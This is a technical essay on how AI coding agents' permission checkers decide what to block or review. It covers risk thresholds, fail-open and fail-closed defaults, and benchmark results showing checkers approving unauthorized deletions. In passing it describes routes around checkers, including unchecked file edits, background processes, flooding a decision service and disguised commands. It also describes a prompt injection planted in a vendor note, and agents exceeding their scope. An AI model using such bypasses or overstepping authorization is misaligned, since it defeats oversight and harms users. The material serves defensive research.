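Using the top of the risk range is much more expensive for blocking than for review. If nothing is known about an action, the top of its range is 1, so the strict rule blocks it. Suppose instead that the range is narrower, from nearly zero to 1.5%, and no reviewer is available. Blocking the action needlessly loses almost $1,000, while running it costs at most about $515 more than blocking it. This favors using the strict rule to decide which actions get reviewed, and blocking on a doubtful estimate only when the possible loss is very large.

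### When a question is better than an estimate

Sometimes the range is wide because nobody has asked the user what they meant. In the branch deletion example, suppose there is a 10% to 60% chance that the user wanted only local branches removed. Rebuilding colleagues' work would cost $2,000, blocking a wanted cleanup would cost $50, and asking would take $2 worth of the user's time. Running the command loses between $200 and $1,200 on average, and blocking it loses between $20 and $45. Asking costs $2 anywhere in that range of probabilities, so it no longer matters whether the decision uses the top of the range or its average.

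Asking the user is the best option when the question costs less than both p × L and (1 − p) × B across the whole range of p, and the user knows the answer. For routine actions, asking costs too much. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the same $2,000 loss amounts to an expected loss of two cents. Asking also doesn't help when the doubt is about what a long script does, because the user may be no better than the trigger at judging that.

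Agents already ask some of these questions unprompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can detect its own uncertainty to some degree. Anthropic cautions that the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

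### How often to check during a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled how often an agent should pause for confirmation. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Most handled errors the same way: they noticed that the result was off, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

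The model turns this routine into expected time. Each step has its own chance of being correct, and one error makes everything after it wrong. If the user last confirmed step i and the next check comes at step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error by j) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T\*(m − 1)]

Here T\* is the expected time from a confirmed step when all later checks are in the best places, and the sum runs over every step m at which the first error could have happened. The program works backward from the last step, choosing the best next check for each position. In a 16-step task, it places a check after nearly every step if each step is at most 70% reliable, but only one, at the end, if each step is 99% reliable.

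Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

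These savings would probably be smaller with a reliable agent. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, whereas the accuracies used in the model imply an error in about two runs out of three. Extra checks only add time when there is no error. The participants also never tried checking after every step, although in simulations the model's schedule was slightly better than random checks at any frequency.

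The model counts only time, so it assumes the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the work. For an agent that is 99% reliable at each step, it would put the only check after a permanent deletion. Under the review rule, a 1% chance of losing $100,000 justifies a reviewer that catches 80% of mistakes and costs up to $800. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

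One proposal is to use the average of the estimates when a step's accuracy is uncertain. A new tool that has worked 9 times out of 10 would then get about the same schedule as one that has worked 900 times out of 1,000. But the lower bound of the 95% interval is about 55% for the new tool, where the model checks after nearly every step, and about 88% for the established one. A fail-closed schedule would use these lower bounds and check the new tool more often until it had a longer record.

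### How many actions the line catches

The number of reviews depends partly on how common serious actions are. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls randomly sampled from traffic on its public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, though Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

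The 0.8% is the share of actions that were irreversible, not the share that were harmful. An email to a customer, for example, is irreversible but usually harmless. The figure also depends on the mix of work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and long jobs with many small edits counted more than short ones. An agent that answers customers all day would have a far higher share of irreversible actions. Claude also could not reliably tell real actions from tests.

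If a trigger holds every action that it rates above the line and every action that it cannot classify, the load is

reviews = number of actions × (share rated above the line + share unclassifiable)

Out of 10,000 actions at Anthropic's rate, about 80 would be irreversible. If the trigger holds all of those for review, plus another 500 (5%) that it can't classify, reviewers get 580 actions. At two minutes each, that is more than 19 hours of work. Cutting the unclassifiable share to 1% would reduce the work to 6 hours. It could also improve safety, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of problems as they get busier.

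If the trigger misclassified 1% of reversible actions as irreversible, it would also add about 99 needless reviews to the 80. A second model check can remove many such cases before a person sees them. At $5 a review, the second stage of Anthropic's checker would save about $4,050 per 10,000 ordinary actions.

### The reject option

In 1970, C. K. Chow published an optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems with a reject option, which lets them decline to answer. Under this rule, the system declines whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for declining (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). If declining means sending an action to review, this is the review rule with a perfect reviewer, p × L > c.

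*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple form of the rule for two classes when both kinds of error carry the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the system declines when the probability of a class is between 20% and 80%. It only has to determine which side of each boundary the probability falls on, not the exact value. A trigger likewise needs a precise estimate only when its range crosses a line.

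An operator who cannot put a price on a review can use coverage and selective risk instead. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without declining, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. The operator can cap selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected loss and declines those above a single threshold.

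A team that can review 100 of every 10,000 actions could set coverage at 99% and review the 100 riskiest. This requires a correct ranking of the actions by risk, but not correct probabilities. However, the 101st riskiest action runs without review no matter how doubtful it is, so a fixed limit on reviews fails open once the team reaches it. To stay fail-closed, the system has to make the agent wait or block the action.

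Each further review also prevents less harm than the one before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the threshold. This is because the next case to be rejected always has a risk equal to the current threshold. In the $100,000 example, the last review worth doing prevents an expected $5 of harm and costs $5.

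Published coverage figures can be higher than a method would achieve on dangerous actions. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a method that acted on 90.9% of a stream of exam questions and kept its running error rate within the limit in all 20 trials. That limit was 30%, which would be far too high for deletions or payments.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it no longer gives the best tradeoff when they contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Conformal calibration avoids relying on the probabilities by setting the threshold from labeled examples. To bound a trigger's miss rate, an operator would proceed as follows:

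1. Collect n harmful actions that played no part in building the trigger, and have the trigger give each one a risk score.
2. For a possible threshold, count the number k of these actions that score too low to be held.
3. Use the highest threshold at which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no greater than the target miss rate.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next harmful action as a miss. Even if the threshold is low enough to hold all n examples, the next harmful action could score lower than any of them. If it comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it scores lowest is 1 / (n + 1). That is the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without holding every action.

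Anthropic's test set contains 52 real dangerous actions. With that many examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/53, or about 1.9%. A 1% guarantee needs 99 examples, and a 0.1% guarantee needs 999. Anthropic's 52 examples could not support a guarantee for its first stage, because the company tuned that stage on them. The method also doesn't limit false blocks. If the trigger gives one harmful example a low risk score, a threshold low enough to hold that example may also hold much of the ordinary traffic.

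The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so being 95% confident about one particular trigger takes more data. With 52 examples and no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 5.6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 examples, according to *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026).

A guarantee can also limit the harmful actions that run as a share of all proposed actions, instead of limiting the miss rate. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this by calibrating a threshold for agents that operate phones. If only one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, a trigger that holds nothing meets a 1% limit even though its miss rate is 100%. If the trigger holds half of all actions, a 1% limit allows up to 2% of those that run to be harmful. On MobileRisk, a benchmark from another group, CORA caught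 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem within single actions. A payment has an amount, a recipient and perhaps a password, and an attacker who changes the recipient does far more damage than one who changes the wording of a message. In one test, a threshold calibrated on whole actions kept the violation rate across all fields to 2.9%, within its 10% limit, but let through every attack on the fields that set an action's target, such as the recipient.

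They therefore calibrated each type of field separately, which left very few examples of the rarest types. Passwords and other credentials had between 0 and 22 examples, depending on the model and the sample, and the average floor ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% across models. To reach a 1% limit, they had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields, and the guarantee then covered only the pooled group. They also describe a version calibrated only on attacked fields, whose guarantee doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

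All of these guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that the new cases and the calibration cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. A new model, a new set of tools or an attacker who changes tactics breaks that condition. When Rahman and colleagues tested attacks in which the detector could no longer match the attacker's exact text, a fixed threshold with a 2% limit let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating their own method on labeled examples of the new attacks reduced violations to 0.04%, but the method then changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields.

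A threshold may keep working after a change even though its guarantee no longer holds. The same researchers calibrated on three sets of tools and tested on a fourth, and their method stayed within its 2% limit in all 24 combinations of model and tool set. Feng and colleagues propose adjusting for a known change by giving more weight to calibration cases from the apps that users now open most. This helps when the mix of apps changes, but it provides no evidence about an app missing from the calibration data.

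An operator may have no labeled failures for a new kind of action. With n = 0, the floor is 1/1, or 100%, so the operator can guarantee a lower miss rate only by holding every such action. A reviewer then judges each one, which also produces the missing labels. Without review, a harmful action gets a label only when somebody notices the damage.

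## What happens when the trigger cannot reach a verdict?

The thresholds in the last section need a risk estimate, which isn't always available. The checker may time out or return a refusal, the rules may not cover the action, or the records needed to judge it may be missing. Some actions never reach a checker. The system needs a separate default for each of these cases.

| Why there is no verdict | Fail closed | Fail open |
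|---|---|---|
| The checker times out or crashes | The action waits, or the system refuses it | The action runs, perhaps with a note in a log |
| The checker refuses to answer | The refusal counts as a block | The refusal counts as no objection |
| No rule covers the action | The system holds the action | The action runs |
| Records are incomplete | The system holds the action as unknown | Missing evidence counts as a clean record |
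| The action bypasses the checker | The system closes off the route | The action runs, and the checker's log does not mention it |

### Timeouts and crashes

*PolicyGuard* (2026) is a filter that keeps confidential data out of the prompts developers send to coding agents. It blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than 10 seconds, returns unreadable output or hits a network error. The reasoning is that a leak is irreversible, while a needless block only inconveniences a developer.

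That argument is weaker for an outage than for a single doubtful prompt, because failing closed during an outage blocks every action. With the checker down, the operator may know only the base rate of harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each block costs $10 in delay, blocking is worthwhile only if a harmful action would cost more than about $10,000. Payments may risk losses that large, but most file edits don't, so it makes sense to set the default separately for each type of action. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes Tracekit, a system that does this. When the service that signs its records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks some classes of tools and lets others run, recording the gap afterward.

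Shaw also measured both defaults on one system, Oathpost. Its decision service must write each decision to a database before answering, and returns an error if it can't. Software on the agent's side then either refuses the call (the "closed" setting) or saves a marker to disk and runs the call unchecked ("open with alert"). Shaw sent up to about 20 calls a second, split between the two settings, killed one component after 20 seconds and restarted it 20 seconds later. The table gives totals over five runs for each component.

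| Component killed | Closed: calls refused | Open with alert: calls run before a decision arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 199 of 2,183 | 62 of 1,888 |
| Decision service | 60 of 1,857 | 41 of 1,770 |
| Cache that holds call counts | 105 of 2,123 | 65 of 1,989 |

Both settings worked as designed. Under the closed setting, no call ran without a recorded approval, and under the open setting, every call left a decision or a marker. A marker helps someone find the unchecked calls later, but it can't undo them. Oathpost defaults to "open with alert", so if an operator writes strict rules but doesn't change this setting, Oathpost stops applying those rules during a crash.

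This can happen even when the checker hasn't gone down completely. When Shaw delayed the database's messages by a twentieth of a second in each direction, the service answered only 173 of the 1,415 closed requests sent during the delay (12%). Each decision needs several exchanges with the database, and later requests queue behind it. The service also returns an error when it already has 64 requests in progress, so under the open setting an attacker could bypass the checks by flooding it. Shaw tested only accidental faults, on a single laptop, so the counts would differ elsewhere.

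Codex fails closed when its checker cannot reach a verdict. The code change that introduced the checker, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, applied this rule to timeouts, failed starts, malformed output and any other review error. An unofficial guide from a month later, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), describes the same behavior.

According to OpenAI, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to reach a denied outcome, but it is reasonable to retry the same action after a timeout. OpenAI also says that any non-denial resets the count of consecutive denials. If that includes timeouts, a checker that often times out would delay Codex in stopping an agent that keeps attempting denied actions.

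According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries a request up to 10 times after a server error or timeout, waiting longer each time, before it shows an error. If the checker's reply is unreadable, Claude Code denies the action. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session opens in manual mode and the user makes the decisions.

A long conversation can also exceed the amount of text the checker can read. Retrying won't help, because the conversation will be just as long. Anthropic says that when this happens with a request to contact a network host, Claude Code denies the request and reuses the denial until new content enters the conversation or Claude Code condenses what the checker reads.

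### When the checker refuses to answer

If the checker is a language model, it may return a refusal instead of a verdict. The actions it has to judge include deleting databases and copying passwords, and a safety filter on the model could wrongly flag a request to assess them as misuse.

Claude Code denies the action in this case but doesn't count the denial toward its limits on repeated denials. This is sensible because a refusal is not evidence that the agent is misbehaving. But Claude Code doesn't send the usual notification or list the action among recent denials, so the user may take longer to notice that the checker has stopped working.

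Claude Code is less strict when a safety filter refuses the checker's final review of everything a helper agent did. It still passes on the helper's results, with a warning to treat them as untrusted. The checker has already handled the helper's actions one at a time, so the final review mainly adds a chance to notice harm visible only in the whole sequence.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that refusals can make a checker look better than it is. They recorded the requests that Claude Code sent to its checker during two sets of test tasks. Without running any of the actions, they then sent the same requests to Claude Opus 5.5, which is a stronger model than the default, Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage.

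| | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions missed | 10 of 24 (42%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| Authorized actions blocked | 23 of 224 (10%) | 134 of 224 (60%) |

The drop in misses came from blocking more actions, not from more accurate classification. The second stage is meant to release acceptable actions that the first stage flagged, but each refusal counted as a block, so it released none of them.

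Compared with Sonnet 5, the refusing model stopped 9 more unauthorized actions and 111 more authorized ones, or about 12 authorized actions for each unauthorized one. The ratio would probably be worse in ordinary work, where unauthorized actions are much rarer than in this test.

The format of the requests may have caused the refusals. Opus 5.5 also refused at the second stage of a separate procedure, which Yang and colleagues modeled on another product's checker. They added a version with one field renamed to avoid these refusals. If a field's name can cause a refusal, the refusal is poor evidence that the action is dangerous.

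Yang and colleagues count a missing verdict as a block, which correctly describes what the product does. But breakdowns can then lower the miss rate, and a checker that crashes on every action has a miss rate of zero. Anyone comparing checkers therefore also needs the false-block rate and the share of requests that got no verdict.

### Actions that no rule covers

*AgentTrust* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) describes a filter that compares an agent's actions with 170 rules and 42 risk patterns. The filter marks an action for review if its own code fails or if it can't reach the language model it uses for ambiguous actions. But if an action matches no rule or pattern, the filter lets it run, unless the operator has changed that default to review.

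The permissive default is deliberate. Harmless commands such as listing a folder or displaying a file match nothing, and holding them all would stop an agent every few seconds. But a dangerous command that nobody thought of also matches nothing. AgentTrust approves both with the same confidence, 0.60, which is twice the 0.30 it assigns when a check fails.

When tests exposed missing rules, Chenglin Yang added the rules and kept those tests in the evaluation. The filter's 96.7% accuracy on 630 scenarios therefore doesn't measure how well it would handle unforeseen commands, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

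AgentTrust's rules mainly list forbidden operations, while Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode uses a list of allowed ones. In this mode, the agent can run commands the user has approved in advance, read-only commands, and calls approved by the user's own scripts. Claude Code denies everything else without asking, so the session never waits for a person. Anthropic recommends the mode for automated jobs whose steps are known ahead of time, such as running a test suite.

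Suppose that 500 of an agent's 10,000 actions are of a kind nobody foresaw, and that one of the 500 is harmful. A list of forbidden operations lets all 500 run, while a list of allowed operations stops them all, including the 499 good ones. Reviewing the stopped actions at $5 each would cost $2,500. If review catches 80% of harmful actions, the allowed list is the better choice when the harmful action would cost more than about $3,100.

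Allowed lists also handle disguised commands better than forbidden lists do. A command can store the letters "rm", the standard delete command, under another name and then call it by that name. A forbidden list that checks for "rm" misses it. AgentTrust has nine methods for rewriting such commands into plain form, but it doesn't run code to uncover what is hidden, so some commands stay disguised. An allowed list of exact commands doesn't need to decode a disguised command, because that command isn't on the list.

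This advantage disappears if the allowed list is too broad. Users have an incentive to broaden it because every missing entry interrupts them. OpenAI advises Codex users to allow specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and warns against allowing every command that starts with "python" or "curl" (a program for transferring data).

Auto mode in Claude Code mixes the two approaches. For destinations, it uses an allowed list. According to Anthropic, this list initially contains only the working folder and the servers already configured for the project, so the checker blocks writes to a company's shared storage until someone adds that storage. For deletions, if no more specific rule applies, the checker falls back on a rule that protects anything the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

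The checker is more lenient when it can't determine whether a code repository is public. It doesn't block an upload for that reason alone and still applies its other rules to the content. Blocking every such upload would interrupt a lot of routine work, but under the current rule, confidential code can reach a public repository if nothing else about the upload looks wrong.

### When the records are incomplete

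A checker may work properly and have a relevant rule, but lack the facts it needs to apply it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

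Their monitor tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to every source the agent used, even if little was copied. Before a consequential action, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. If the history needed to judge the action is incomplete, the verdict is "unknown".
2. If the history is complete and the action's combined effect would break the user's policy, the verdict is "violation".
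3. Otherwise, the verdict is "allowed".

Checking for completeness first prevents an incomplete history from passing as a clean one. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor as a gate that blocks both violations and unknowns, using two agents built on small open models with about 8 billion parameters. The test included 120 runs with an attack and 120 without.

| | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
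| Llama agent: runs with an unsafe effect | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Llama agent: harmless tasks completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen agent: runs with an unsafe effect | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Qwen agent: harmless tasks completed | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented about 88% of the unsafe effects for each agent but also blocked four harmless tasks. These results come from scripted scenarios with trusted and complete records, which ordinary software often doesn't provide.

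In a separate test, blocking actions the monitor marked "unknown" raised the share of violations stopped from 89% to 94% and the number of acceptable actions stopped from 5 to 7. Among 120 actions that broke the policy, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Among 120 acceptable actions, it wrongly flagged 5 and returned "unknown" for 2.

Six of the eight unknown verdicts were for violations, but that share was so high only because half the test cases were violations. Violations were three times as likely as acceptable actions to get an unknown verdict. If one action in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use, an action with an unknown verdict has about a 1 in 330 chance of being harmful, so nearly all unknowns would be harmless. These estimates rest on very few cases.

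Hossain and colleagues then removed part of the records. With the gate on, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% for the Llama agent with full records. Unsafe effects rose only from 6 to 8 of 120 runs, even though the monitor identified 51 of the 80 violations that depend on earlier steps, down from 69. Because the gate blocked actions with an unknown verdict, the missing records mostly caused unfinished work.

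Hossain and colleagues propose sending unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing, instead of silently blocking them. For the invoice task, the request could state that there is no record of which files went into report.csv. The user could then open the file and look for raw rows. A plain request to send report.csv to the auditor would give the user no reason to look. They haven't tested this proposal, and it only works if the person can find out what the monitor could not.

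Oathpost can record a result as unknown and still treat it as an approval. Its cache counts how often an agent has made each call. If the cache fails, Oathpost refuses calls from roles that must follow the policy and fail closed. For other roles, it still makes a decision, treating the counts as zero. The log correctly marks the affected rules as "not evaluated", but an agent that had reached its limit for a call could keep making that call until the cache recovered.

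A monitor can return "unknown" only if it can detect that something is missing. In one test, Shaw set Oathpost's database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk. Across five runs, crashes erased 7 decisions that the service had already sent out, with at least one lost in each run. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. But the crashes erased the newest entries, so the shortened logs passed every check. A monitor that relied on such a log would have treated an incomplete history as complete.

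### Actions that never reach the checker

A checker can time out or return "unknown" only on actions it receives. Coverage is the share of actions that pass through the checker. The rest run by default, so a system with a strict checker can still fail open.

Ji and colleagues measured this gap in Claude Code's auto mode, using deliberately ambiguous requests. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. Even a checker that blocked every action it received would have let these edits through. The gap did the most harm in tasks that involved cleaning up stored files. When the command for managing those files was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead, which had much the same effect as running the command.

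Project edits are exempt on the assumption that the user can review and reverse them. That is reasonable for source code, but less so when a file in the project folder, such as a list of running jobs, controls something else. Anthropic's published list of protected files covers settings for common programming tools, but it can't include every file that another program might treat as an instruction.

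Routes around a checker also depend on where it sits. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, identified 15 paths by which an agent can act and compared them with eight ways of placing controls. A common placement is a gateway, a service that inspects calls on their way to outside tools. It can read those calls in full but can't see a program that the agent starts on its own machine. By their analysis, five paths bypass every control placed above the kernel, the core of the operating system:

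- The agent's own software works directly on files or network connections.
- The agent contacts another program on the same machine, which acts for it or passes the request on.
- The agent hands a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A command starts a background process that continues after the command has finished.
- An outside tool sends a request back to the agent.

The first path isn't always open. *guardscope* gives Claude Code's file-editing tool as one example, but Claude Code does send edits outside the project folder to its checker. Toyoda and colleagues ran only four of the 15 paths, including just the first of these five.

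Moving the control into the kernel covers nearly all of the paths, but gives the checker less evidence. A kernel monitor can record that a program opened a network connection, but not what it sent, and its records include activity from unrelated programs. Some actions that used to bypass the checker would then reach it without enough evidence for a verdict, and a fail-closed system would have to hold them.

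Another option is to close the unchecked routes. If the operating system blocks direct network connections, an agent has to send its traffic through the gateway. Codex's sandbox does something similar for network access, but any routes it leaves open are still unprotected.

Toyoda and colleagues look for any remaining routes around the control by comparing the kernel's record of what the agent did with the control's record of what it checked. An action that appears only in the kernel's record bypassed the control. An operator could run the same comparison on harmless test tasks before giving an agent access to anything valuable.

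## Are doubtful cases judged less serious than they are?

The defaults for missing verdicts don't help when a checker returns a clear verdict that is too lenient. In independent tests with ambiguous requests, checkers approved 54% to 93% of the unauthorized actions they reviewed. Most of those actions broke a rule that wasn't in the user's messages or any tool's output, so the checker had no way to apply it. In fewer cases, the evidence was available, but the checker or the agent gave it too little weight.

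### A test built from ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench to test Claude Code's auto mode on requests with clear goals but unclear limits. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the benchmark's 128 requests, which cover four kinds of task: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting artifacts (files from earlier work, such as experiment results). Each task has 32 versions, which vary in how precisely the user names the target, how many objects the request covers and how risky the system is.

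The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labeled each one as authorized or unauthorized, and people checked the labels.

| | Unauthorized actions let through | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions the checker reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%. The 51 misses that appear only in the first row were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the checker.

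The checker blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorized ones, so its verdicts did not separate the two groups. The verdicts did vary with how dangerous an action looked. According to Machine Heart, the overall miss rate fell from 94.4% for requests about a single object to 77.6% for the broadest requests. The false-block rate rose from 9.2% on low-risk systems to 34.8% on high-risk ones. For example, deleting a colleague's branch can look harmless because only one branch is affected, while a bulk deletion that the user requested looks alarming on a shared server.

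### Why Anthropic's miss rate is so much lower

Anthropic reported that the same product missed 17% of dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this and their 81.0% to a different workload and don't see a contradiction. Part of the gap arises because the 81.0% includes file edits that the checker never received, so the closer comparison is with 70.3%, the miss rate without those edits.

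The dangerous actions also differ. Someone had noticed each of Anthropic's 52, at the time or afterward, whereas AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden objects side by side and counts every wrong choice, including ones a user might overlook. Anthropic's acceptable actions were ordinary work, most of it routine, while those in AmPermBench closely resemble the unauthorized ones.

Adding the miss rate to the false-block rate makes the two results easier to compare. A checker that blocked actions at random would total 100% however strict it was. If it blocked 30% of everything, it would miss 70% of the unauthorized actions and falsely block 30% of the authorized ones. A perfect checker would total zero. Anthropic's figures add up to about 17%, and those for the reviewed actions in AmPermBench to 102%. The checker is therefore good at telling destructive actions from routine ones, but on AmPermBench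 it did no better than chance at telling a permitted deletion from a forbidden one.

Neither figure gives the miss rate in ordinary use. If one in five dangerous actions were like the benchmark's and the rest were like those Anthropic collected, the checker would miss about 28% of the dangerous actions it reviewed.

### Three products on the same requests

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code, to Codex and to Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba. They configured Codex so that its checker reviewed commands that change something, even inside the sandbox, so the test covers deletions that Codex would normally run without review. An action counted as authorized only if the reference answer allowed every object the action named.

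| | Unauthorized actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones (p ≥ 0.32). Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorized actions slightly more often. Claude Code blocked 46% of unauthorized actions and 37% of authorized ones, but with only 24 unauthorized actions, the test could not detect a difference of that size. The miss rates also can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions.

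The agents proposed unauthorized actions mostly when they had to work out the target themselves. When the user named the target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an unauthorized action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When the user gave only a range of work tickets and didn't write "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each did so for 31% of requests, and Codex for 75%.

Yang and colleagues then sent the recorded actions back to the checkers without running them, changing one condition at a time. A stronger model did not help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. The researchers also had nine models judge the same set of actions using the same procedure. The model that best separated authorized from unauthorized actions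 still missed 29% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

More facts about the targets did not reduce misses overall either. Across all models, the miss rate was 58% with the standard information, 62% when the checker could also read tool outputs, and 59% when it was also told each target's current owner and status. The false-block rate fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied by model. With both kinds of fact, the share of unauthorized actions missed fell from 80% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5 but rose from 36% to 53% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

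The extra facts did little because the checker lacked the rules that made them relevant. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. These rules limited the work to one owner, one environment or one component of the software. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment artifacts from a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed only the user's own artifacts to be deleted, but the request did not mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's artifacts, and the checker approved. Information about who owned the files would not have changed the verdict, because the checker had no rule about ownership.

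### What changes when the user states the scope

Yang and colleagues next stated the authorization scope in a sentence added to each request. For one cleanup task, the sentence permitted deleting only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the login component. It set conditions but did not list the permitted objects. The same checkers then judged the same actions again.

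| | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting rates differ from the earlier ones because the checkers sometimes changed their verdicts when asked again. The range for Codex covers two runs, and Codex's drop in false blocks could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

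Facts about the targets became useful once the scope was clear. Under the common procedure, stating the scope cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs reduced it to 2%, and adding each target's owner and status reduced it to 1%. The outputs mattered most for cancelling jobs, because a cancellation command contains only an identifier such as "abc123". The models missed 60% of unauthorized cancellations without the outputs, even when given the rule, and 4% with them. Claude Code's checker doesn't receive tool outputs, so it often can't determine whose job the agent is trying to cancel.

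The agents' own behavior changed even more. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an unauthorized action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with unauthorized changes. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the reference answer required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code left many tasks unfinished because it kept trying to write to memory files and its requests were denied.

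These figures show the most that clearer requests could achieve, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so each was correct and complete. A user in a hurry might forget to mention ownership or get the environment wrong, and they did not test partial or mistaken statements. Yang and colleagues contrast their result with *Intent Contracts*, a separate test that clarified only which environment the user meant. Agents in that test still changed the wrong target in 40–49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

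*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found a similar effect for general rules that apply to every task, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. Beno used synthetic tool calls to test models that return a probability for each rule. Each rule was first a one-sentence definition, and Beno then added examples of what it does and doesn't cover. With the examples, one model, Jev 1.14, detected 98.2% of rule violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. All 23 models detected more violations, and 21 raised fewer false alarms.

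The cutoff for a violation stayed at a probability of 0.5 throughout, so these gains did not come from changing it. Three strong models kept nearly all of the gain when ordinary paragraphs replaced the lists of examples, which suggests that the added information mattered more than its format. But the examples spelled out boundaries that the labelers had used, so they too came close to giving the models the answers. The scores also leave out calls that the labelers marked "unknown", the doubtful cases that a fail-closed rule is meant to handle. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is building a product around such rules.

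### Is it rounding down if nobody stated the rule?

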